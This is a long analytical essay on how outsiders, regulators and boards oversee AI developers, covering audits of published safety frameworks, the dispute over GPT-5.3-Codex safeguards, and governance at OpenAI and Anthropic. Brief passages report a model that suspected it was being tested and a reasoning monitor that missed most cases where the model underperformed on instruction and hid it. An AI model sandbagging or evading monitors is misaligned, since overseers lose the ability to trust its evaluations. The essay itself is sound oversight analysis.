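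Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5. The published study reports that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. An earlier version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), gives figures for 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, about 1.6 times as many as state examiners, and 69% of the downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so they partly reversed the federal downgrades. The two groups differed most on the score for a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgement.

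Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital when federal examiners were in charge, and some of their figures began to shift in the two quarters before a federal visit. An AI developer that knows when its strictest evaluator will arrive could prepare in the same way.

The softer ratings were associated with worse outcomes. States with more bank failures had a wider gap between federal and state ratings. A bank whose past gap was one standard deviation wider was 40% more likely to end up on the problem-bank list. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns do not prove that leniency caused the worse outcomes.

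They also looked at what happened when banks moved from joint federal and state oversight every year to alternating visits, which saved money. Over the next two years, these banks got better ratings and reported fewer bad loans than similar banks outside the scheme. The researchers interpret this as softer supervision. They assume the stricter examiner had prevailed when both were involved, whereas under the new scheme that examiner had a say only half the time.

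The study provides little evidence about free riding, because the law determined whose turn it was to examine each bank. It does show that assigning the task has limits, since every bank was examined on schedule but how strict the examination was still depended on who conducted it.

### When duplication helps

In 1969, the political scientist Martin Landau made the best-known case for overlapping agencies. He argued that duplication can make a system more reliable than any of its parts, as a backup does in engineering, provided the parts fail independently. If three reviewers each catch half of all breaches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 87.5%, because all three miss only one breach in eight.

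Reviewers of the same developer may well share a blind spot. Suppose that 40% of breaches leave no trace in the material the developer hands over, and that each reviewer independently catches five in six of the rest. Each reviewer then catches half of all breaches. Three together catch just under 60%, and adding more reviewers would never raise the figure above 60%.

Reviewers may also relax when they know that others will look. For example, two reviewers who would each catch 50% of problems alone might each catch only 25% when both review. Together they would then catch about 44%, fewer than either would have caught alone. Gailmard cites a related 2003 model by Ting in which backup agencies do not necessarily make a bureaucracy more reliable once each acts strategically.

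Duplication therefore works best when each reviewer has a definite duty to check and uses different evidence or methods. A lead agency can make clear who should act, and a shared budget can remove the reason to wait for another reviewer to do it. Sharing findings saves repeated work, but in Gailmard's model it also gives each committee a reason to leave the audit to the other. Overseers who share findings avoid this free riding only if they also share the cost or divide the tasks.

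These conditions hold only partly among the overseers of AI developers. The European Union comes closest to having a lead agency, since its AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. No body has that role across countries. In the United States, regulators and legislators have opened separate inquiries into OpenAI.

The outside testing of Astra had some of the right features. OpenAI published findings from several testers in one system card, so every overseer could read them. The testers also had different specialities, which reduced duplication but left fewer people able to catch an expert's mistake. If SecureBio had missed a biological danger, Apollo's deception researchers would have been unlikely to find it. The testers' errors were not fully independent either, because they all relied on OpenAI for access and were all testing a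 model that often suspected it was under test. The findings in the card concern the model's behaviour, and the card names no outsider assigned to check whether OpenAI had followed its own procedure.

### Why it is hard to be strict alone

The bank study also suggests why a government may hold back even when it knows that nobody else will act. State examiners were most lenient, relative to federal ones, when the local economy was weak. The gap in ratings was about 50% wider when unemployment was one standard deviation higher. Limited resources also played a part, since states that spent more on training or had more experienced examiners were closer to the federal standard. The researchers found no evidence that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job there.

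More new banks also set up in the states with softer examiners. This is only a correlation, but a government considering being strict with AI developers would fear a similar result. Suppose one of five countries can impose a check worth 3 to each of them, or 15 in total, but it alone would lose 8 in investment. Even if it is certain that the other four won't act, it won't either, because it would lose 8 to gain 3. This is a harder problem than the volunteer's dilemma, where an overseer who expects no help does the job herself. If all five acted together, the developer would have no softer country among them to move to, and much of the loss might disappear.

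A company that delays a release loses sales, while the public still faces the danger from its rivals' models. OpenAI's framework has a clause to account for less careful rivals, and in 2026 Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause. Employees who object alone also risk their jobs, so they may prefer to act together.

The comparison with banks may overstate the danger for a large market. A bank can often choose its supervisor by choosing its charter, but the government of a large market can make any AI developer that wants to sell there follow its rules, wherever the developer has its offices. A small country has less leverage because a developer loses less by staying away. Strictness may also have a lower economic cost than governments fear. In the bank study, lending grew at least as fast under federal examiners as under state ones, at least over the year or so that each was in charge.

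## What can be checked from published documents alone?

An outsider can compare what a developer has promised in public with what it has published since. This check is cheap and needs nobody's permission. Most other checks are expensive, which gives overseers a reason to wait for one another to act. Academics and small non-profits have made this comparison for most of the large AI companies. In 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project used it to accuse OpenAI of breaking a California law.

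### How to audit on paper

The auditor first copies each promise word for word, noting the document's version and date, and then breaks it into parts she can test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) when a model has High capability in cybersecurity and the company uses it internally on a large scale. To check this, the auditor has to find out whether the model has High capability, how widely staff use it, and whether the safeguards meet the stated standard.

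A reviewer can also check whether a company says it "will" do something or only that it "may", since it can hardly break the second kind of statement. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) sorted OpenAI's framework in this way, separating what it requires from what it encourages or merely allows. They reached the conclusion stated in their paper's title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

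An outside reviewer should decide what would count as keeping a promise before looking at the evidence, or she may fit the standard to whatever she finds. She then searches the company's system cards, policies and announcements, and records one of four results: the company kept the promise, the company broke it, there is no evidence either way, or the wording is too ambiguous to say. Missing evidence does not count as a breach, because a company may have kept a promise without publishing the proof.

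Dates are easy to check. Anyone could see, for example, that Google had not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it first made the model available in 2025. Numerical limits also help, though they don't settle every dispute. Gallagher's Midas Project article, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes a rule that xAI published in August 2025. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Because the limit was numerical, the only question left in dispute was which models it covered.

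The auditor also has to know which model a document describes. Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers, plausibly, that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only Google could confirm this.

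### Scoring companies on their promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to eight promises that AI companies made to the US government. The promises include adversarial testing, public reporting and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Fifteen companies signed up in 2023, and Apple followed in 2024.

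The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the original wording and scored all 16 companies on each one, for a total of 480 scores. They used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company got a point for a question if its documents were enough to show that the answer was yes.

Wang and colleagues scored OpenAI highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), ahead of Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. The average was 53%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights. The paper gives the average on that promise as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.

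A zero means that the researchers did not find enough evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may have broken it, kept it without publishing proof, or published proof where the researchers did not look. Only one of the eight promises was to report anything to the public, and a company has good reason not to reveal its defences to potential thieves. The zeros on weight security are therefore better evidence that companies disclosed little than that they neglected security. Still, each of the three questions on weight security earned at least one company a point, so it is hard to argue that all disclosure would be dangerous.

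A point can also mislead. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted those steps. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which hides child sexual exploitation from anyone trying to detect it.

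Two of the researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 76% of the scores. Random scoring would produce agreement about half the time, so this is better than chance but well short of a repeatable measurement. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. For example, one promise was to "empower" trust and safety teams. The researchers took this to mean that a company names such a team and gives it adequate resources or authority, a test that only Google and Inflection passed.

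The scores also can't show whether the promises changed the companies' behavior. All 16 companies received the point for reporting what their models can do, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

A second study assessed companies' promises rather than their conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They published the study in December 2025 and have since revised it.

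Researchers scored AI developers' published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than tentative ones such as "we may consider".

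Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the deliberately ambitious standard explains only part of the low scores.

The scores for audits matter most to an outsider because an audit could provide information that the published documents leave out. The table shows eight of the 12 companies.

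| Developer | Overall score | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% |

Anthropic's 75% for external audit is less reassuring than it looks. The company promised a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that staff had written the required reports and that the right people had approved them, but would not have to say whether the safeguards worked.

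G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest for promising annual audits of compliance and outside advice on its models' abilities and safeguards. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. OpenAI got half marks for outside checks of its security controls and safeguards, but it does not promise an audit of whether it follows its own framework. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

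These scores measure what companies wrote, which can differ from what they do. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing test results. A careful company with a terse framework may score worse than one that promises a lot and does little, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't tell the two apart without independent audits. They also did not judge whether the promised processes were any good, so a company that set its danger threshold far too high would still get credit for having one.

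OpenAI scored 83% in the study by Wang and colleagues, who checked whether a company had published evidence of meeting a low bar. It scored 33% in the study by Stelling and colleagues, who assessed how closely a company's written rules resemble those of a mature high-risk industry. The two scores are compatible because they measure different things, and neither is the probability that OpenAI will keep its commitments in its next release.

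### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need safeguards against misalignment?

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first release it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project soon alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its framework requires at that level. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's denial in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. Such a violation could also be illegal, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

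The dispute is about one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. In the safeguards column, OpenAI wrote "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", followed by a reference to an appendix and the words "for large-scale internal deployment". That column contains no other condition. The words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear one column to the left, where OpenAI describes the risk. Long-range autonomy means a model can carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction.

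The Midas Project reads the safeguards column literally, so High cyber ability alone is enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI also applies the autonomy condition from the risk column. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording was "ambiguous". It said it had intended to require the safeguards only for models that combine High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, and would make this clearer in future versions.

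The framework offers some support for both OpenAI and the Midas Project. The heading above the safeguards, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", suggests that each safeguard is meant for the risk beside it, and OpenAI describes the misalignment risk only for autonomous models. But OpenAI introduces the table as setting out "safeguards for those thresholds", and the threshold for High cyber ability does not mention long-range autonomy. A second table, on abilities that OpenAI is still researching, lists a misalignment report as a potential response to long-range autonomy in a model that is High in any category. This entry fits OpenAI's reading, but it also fits the Midas Project's, since it would extend the duty to autonomous models that are High only in biology.

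Readings from before the dispute are useful because people had not yet taken sides. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treated High cyber ability as the trigger, but added "probably". After the release, Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same view. The Midas Project's reading is not the only possible one, but it is the more natural one, because a drafter who wants to limit a duty normally puts the limit next to it.

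OpenAI's own card largely settles what the company had in place. OpenAI wrote that it monitored internal use of the model, but not in real time, and that this monitoring could not prevent harm in a way "that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI had probably not met the standard. Some doubt remains because the table gives no figure for "large-scale". Because the duty concerns use inside the company, OpenAI could have breached it without releasing the model.

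OpenAI reads the case as depending on whether the model had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability on substitute tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. OpenAI admits that it has no robust test for the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The system card also reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still producing new results on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. This does not prove the Midas Project's point, because persisting in a test is different from carrying out an attack without direction.

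Published documents show that OpenAI applied two standards of caution. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but for autonomy it relied on having no evidence that the model had the ability. The documents can't show which conclusion about autonomy was correct.

The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. A reader can confirm that it did not, because the clarification appeared in the card published with the model. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in in July.

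### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it identifies as the document California's law requires. The framework divides the most serious risks into four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Every category except manipulation has three defined tiers.

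The Midas Project also accuses OpenAI of not giving any model a tier since then. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 14 September that the tiers do not appear in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed these models, "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulation.

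Anyone with the cards can check whether they contain risk tiers. It is harder to tell whether leaving them out broke a promise. OpenAI writes in its framework, "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". This sentence describes an assessment without mentioning publication, and "where appropriate and practicable" lets the company judge when to make one. OpenAI also says that it reviews the tiers in each category before accepting a risk, and that it documents why the risk is acceptable. Staff could have done all of this without publishing the results.

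The Midas Project could prove a breach from the cards alone only if the framework's section on model reporting or the law required OpenAI to publish the tiers. Otherwise, staff may have assigned tiers without publishing them, and an outsider would need OpenAI's internal records to find out.

In some categories a reader can work out the tier without OpenAI's help. Tier 3 for cyber offence has almost the same definition as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, so Astra, which OpenAI declared Critical, must be Tier 3. Tiers 2 and 3 for biological and chemical weapons match High and Critical in the same way, so the public loses little information from the missing labels there.

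The Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, as the Midas Project notes, although it covers some of the ingredients, such as self-improvement. Under OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, a model reaches Tier 2 if it can do complex, sustained work at roughly the level of an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. According to Astra's system card, a monitor of this kind missed most of the cases in which researchers had told the model to underperform and hide it. An outsider might conclude that Astra belongs in Tier 2 or above. OpenAI could reply that obeying an instruction to evade one monitor is not reliable evasion, or that most of these tiers "remain exploratory". If OpenAI had published Astra's tier with a paragraph of reasons, outsiders would have had a specific claim to dispute.

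### When the promise changes

An audit based on published documents assumes that the developer has not withdrawn the commitment being checked. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include what the company called a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It required Anthropic to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready.

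Even then, the pledge allowed an exception. Stelling and colleagues, who scored version 2.2 from May 2025, quote a clause saying Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate.

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes compliance harder to check. Under the old pledge, an outsider had to find out whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were in place. An outsider now also has to know whether Anthropic had a significant lead, which depends on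 rivals' unreleased models and on what counts as significant. If Anthropic continues development, outsiders will struggle to show that it should have paused.

Gallagher quotes two of the company's reasons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic gave in to this pressure.

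Karnofsky's argument is more interesting for a checker because it concerns the part of the process that outsiders see least, the finding that a model is below the threshold. A strict pledge gives a company more incentive to reach that finding. A looser pledge may therefore lead to more candid assessments, though it also binds the company less. To find out whether it has, an outsider would need to compare Anthropic's internal assessments from before and after the change.

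Critics see the change as proof that companies abandon voluntary rules when they become expensive to follow. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and commitments to outside audits, but asks it to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments".

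Gallagher also objects that, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The company's more detailed policy stayed voluntary. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the framework would probably pass it, because the company designed the framework to be easy to meet. Gallagher writes as a campaigner, but Stelling and colleagues also judged the framework less comprehensive than the voluntary policy and scored the policy instead.

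Anthropic announced its change and explained it at length, but Stelling and colleagues found changes at two other companies without a clear justification. In an earlier version of its framework, Google DeepMind set one threshold at AI that was "substantially accelerating" AI research compared with the rate in 2020–2024, and gave a doubling as an example. In the next version, it removed the example and compared the pace with "historical rates". Anyone checking the threshold would then have to choose both the baseline and the size of the increase, and Google DeepMind could reasonably reject those choices. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so a checker could no longer ask whether a particular council had met.

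xAI revised its rules just after a major release. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August xAI published a final version without them. A checker who uses the August text has no threshold to apply to those results. One who uses the February text finds that Grok 4 was over the limit, but xAI can answer that the limit was only a draft.

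Outsiders can protect themselves against unannounced edits by saving a dated copy of every framework on the day of a release. Developers could make that unnecessary by keeping old versions online with a log of changes, as OpenAI does in an appendix to the Preparedness Framework, and by stating in each system card which version they applied.

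## Can a company's board check its own management?

Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, lets directors look beyond published documents and inspect their company's records for any purpose reasonably related to their role as directors. The board can also question staff, hire its own experts and dismiss the chief executive.

Directors mostly see what management shows them. Most have other jobs, and before each meeting they receive papers that executives have written or approved. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so a director with no reason for suspicion takes little legal risk by reading the summary and not investigating further.

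### The duty to have a reporting system

The law sets a minimum standard for board oversight. In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), a Delaware court held that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. Directors breach this duty if they don't try to set up such a system, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders can sue the directors on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, but they must show bad faith, not just carelessness.

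For two decades these suits almost always failed. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The directors answered that the company had to follow food safety regulations and that managers briefed them on operations in general. Delaware's Supreme Court found this insufficient and let the case proceed. It reasoned that food safety is central to a company that makes only ice cream, so the board itself needed some way of monitoring it.

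A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it, and that managers reported on it only when they chose to. They also alleged that after the first crash, the directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. In 2021 the judge allowed the main claims to go ahead. The parties then settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, so no court tried the allegations.

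The shareholders built their case largely from Boeing's own records, which Delaware lets shareholders inspect if they have a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. Where the minutes did not mention safety, the judge was willing to infer that the board had not discussed it. The judge could draw that inference because it was clear which records ought to exist. In 2025 Delaware limited these inspections mainly to formal papers such as minutes and board materials, which makes it harder for shareholders to learn what managers knew but did not pass on.

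A court could well regard dangerous model behaviour as central to an AI developer's business in the same way. But a board can probably meet the duty by having a safety committee, scheduled reports and proper minutes, even if the reports are misleading or the committee draws the wrong conclusion from them. The duty is also hard to enforce at a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. As the *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains, usually only the directors themselves and the state attorney general can sue a nonprofit's directors for breaching their duties.

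### Why a strict board may be told less

A reporting system may still carry little information if executives have reasons to withhold it. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the board can also use the information to interfere with his plans. A more independent board monitors him more closely, so he may tell it less. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a board that is friendly to management. Aghion and Tirole's agent withholds information for much the same reason, but Adams and Ferreira's executive also gives up the board's advice by doing so.

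A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that an informed board overrules the chief executive with probability p, which costs him an amount L, and otherwise gives him advice worth A to him. An uninformed board can do neither. He shares his information if

(1 − p) × A > p × L.

Suppose a chief executive gains 10 when the board advises him and loses 30 when it overrules him. He will share information only with a board that would overrule him less than 25% of the time. For the public, suppose a justified veto is worth 40 and good advice is worth 10. A board that would overrule him 20% of the time gets all his information and produces an average public benefit of 16 (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10). A board that would overrule him 60% of the time gets none and produces no benefit. If it could get the same information without his cooperation, it would produce an average benefit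 of 28.

The model only partly fits an AI company. Directors may help a chief executive raise money or deal with governments, but he has little need for their advice on test results because his own researchers know far more. If the advice is worth 1 to him instead of 10, he stays silent unless the chance of being overruled is below about 3%. The board would then gain almost nothing by being friendly, and would need a right to the evidence or a source other than the chief executive. The simple version of the model also leaves out the risk that the board discovers his silence and dismisses him, as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

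### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a nonprofit controlled its business, and the nonprofit's directors had no duty to increase investors' profits. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a May 2024 interview on *The TED AI Show* that the board learned of the release from Twitter. She also said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

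Keach Hagey (2025) reported in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* that Altman told the board a joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4. When Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the panel had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and that a director heard about it from an employee.

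The directors got more evidence from executives who bypassed Altman. Ilya Sutskever testified in 2025 that, while chief scientist and a director, he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, drawing heavily on material from the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. He had kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

OpenAI's directors had the formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed him, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications", but gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, promised jobs to all of them. Altman was back within five days. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only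 Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

OpenAI's new board commissioned an inquiry from the law firm WilmerHale, but the company published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion in firing Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

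Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, cited these findings to rebut the claim that safety had required Altman's removal. They also argued that ChatGPT had been a research project built on an already available model, which makes the board's ignorance of the launch less alarming. Much of the summary is compatible with Toner's complaint that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for that reason without believing that any particular product is dangerous. The summary does not address the specific incidents she describes, so an outsider would need the full report and the evidence behind it to judge them.

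The story is consistent with Adams and Ferreira's model, since the board was independent and had little to offer the chief executive. But the order of events fits the model less well, because by the directors' account the silence began at least a year before they took drastic action. Poor information may therefore have made the board strict, rather than the reverse. The directors could detect the problem only because people other than Altman gave them documents.

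### Did employees and investors pull the board off course?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) offers an explanation for the board's defeat. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to protect directors from profit-seeking shareholders, but then paid employees and large technology companies partly in claims on future profits. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want profit, like shareholders, and also supply labour or computing power that the company can't do without.

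Investors valued OpenAI at $29 billion in one sale of employees' shares and at $80 billion in the next, which closed in February 2024. While Altman was out as chief executive, investors were pulling back from such deals and considering marking the company's shares down to zero. Employees who helped bring him back were therefore also protecting their own wealth. Microsoft had leverage too, and Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without Microsoft's servers.

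The chapter describes its account of the episode as speculative. Employees may have supported Altman because they trusted him, or because the board had dismissed him without an explanation they could assess. Almost all the staff threatened to resign, which is evidence of their power but doesn't indicate which of these reasons they had.

Anthropic's executives have also argued that the same thing could not happen there. In 2024 its general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME that Amazon and Google, the company's largest corporate investors, held no voting shares. A source told the magazine that each owned less than 15% of the company. This addresses control through voting, but the chapter's argument does not depend on votes. Microsoft did not need a vote on OpenAI's board in 2023, because it could offer jobs to OpenAI's staff and OpenAI needed its servers.

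The chapter suggests giving employees more shares when the company meets safety goals. Someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had begun to favour profit could manipulate the measure. The chapter therefore presents an outside referee, modelled on Anthropic's oversight body, as a better option.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 with five trustees who own no shares in the company. Its main power is to choose and remove directors. According to company documents that TIME reviewed in 2024, the trust elected one of the five directors at the time and was due to elect two from that July and three from that November.

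The trust therefore influences a release mainly through the directors it chooses. Anthropic has said that its board will make the important decisions. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model could go ahead. They had to share the decision and the underlying report with the board and the trust before proceeding, but they did not need the trust's consent. Trustees who objected could try to persuade the directors or replace those they had chosen, but replacing directors would probably take too long to stop a launch planned for the next week.

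The trustees rely mostly on Anthropic for information. The company gives them advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the business, and the policy entitled them to the reports behind release decisions. These rights resemble those of an ordinary board and have the same weakness, because the people whose judgement is being checked write the reports.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect one another, which protects them from dismissal by the chief executive. But Anthropic's executives picked the first five, and a large enough majority of voting shareholders can rewrite the trust's rules without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic describes this power as a safeguard in case the trust's design is flawed. By early 2025, two of the original trustees had left and the trust had not replaced them.

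It is also unclear who would act against trustees who neglected their task. The trust agreement is not public, but Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company and some large shareholders can sue to enforce it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who damage the company but would be unlikely to sue those who let it take profitable risks.

Even the directors chosen by the trust owe duties to shareholders, which Israel gave as one reason they probably could not act as drastically as OpenAI's board had. This may reassure investors, but it also gives those directors less freedom to put safety first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Israel called this "a flexibility, not a mandate" and said he knew of no way for the public to sue directors who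 used it too little.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit still controls. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for a list of promises. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI places the Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit. It also requires the corporation's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that very capable AI benefits humanity, not investors' financial interests.

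On paper, the committee has more direct power over releases than Anthropic's trust does. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is below every risk threshold that would block its release. The memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders don't know how far this right extends.

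The Preparedness Framework, which predates the restructuring, describes a more passive role for the board's committee. It gives the final say to OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone he names. He can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The committee receives "visibility into processes" and may demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 still refers readers to this description. The public documents therefore don't make clear whether the committee must approve each release or a release goes ahead unless somebody objects. If the latter, the committee can stop a release only if it learns about the problem in time.

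The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company regularly shares with its board, plus any other board material about AI safety and security. But these rights don't give him access to bad results that executives withhold from the board. The nonprofit can also use the company's staff and research free of charge, and its board makes the final decision on what it reasonably needs. It could use this right to hire or borrow engineers for the committee, whose members are all part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

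The memorandum does not say who can remove the committee's members, but the nonprofit's board would normally decide, since the committee is part of it. As of September 2026, every member of that board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the committee depends on people who share responsibility for the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives OpenAI a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who serve only on the nonprofit's board. With a few weeks left, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not yet named the second. The nonprofit must tell California's Attorney General in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not give him a veto.

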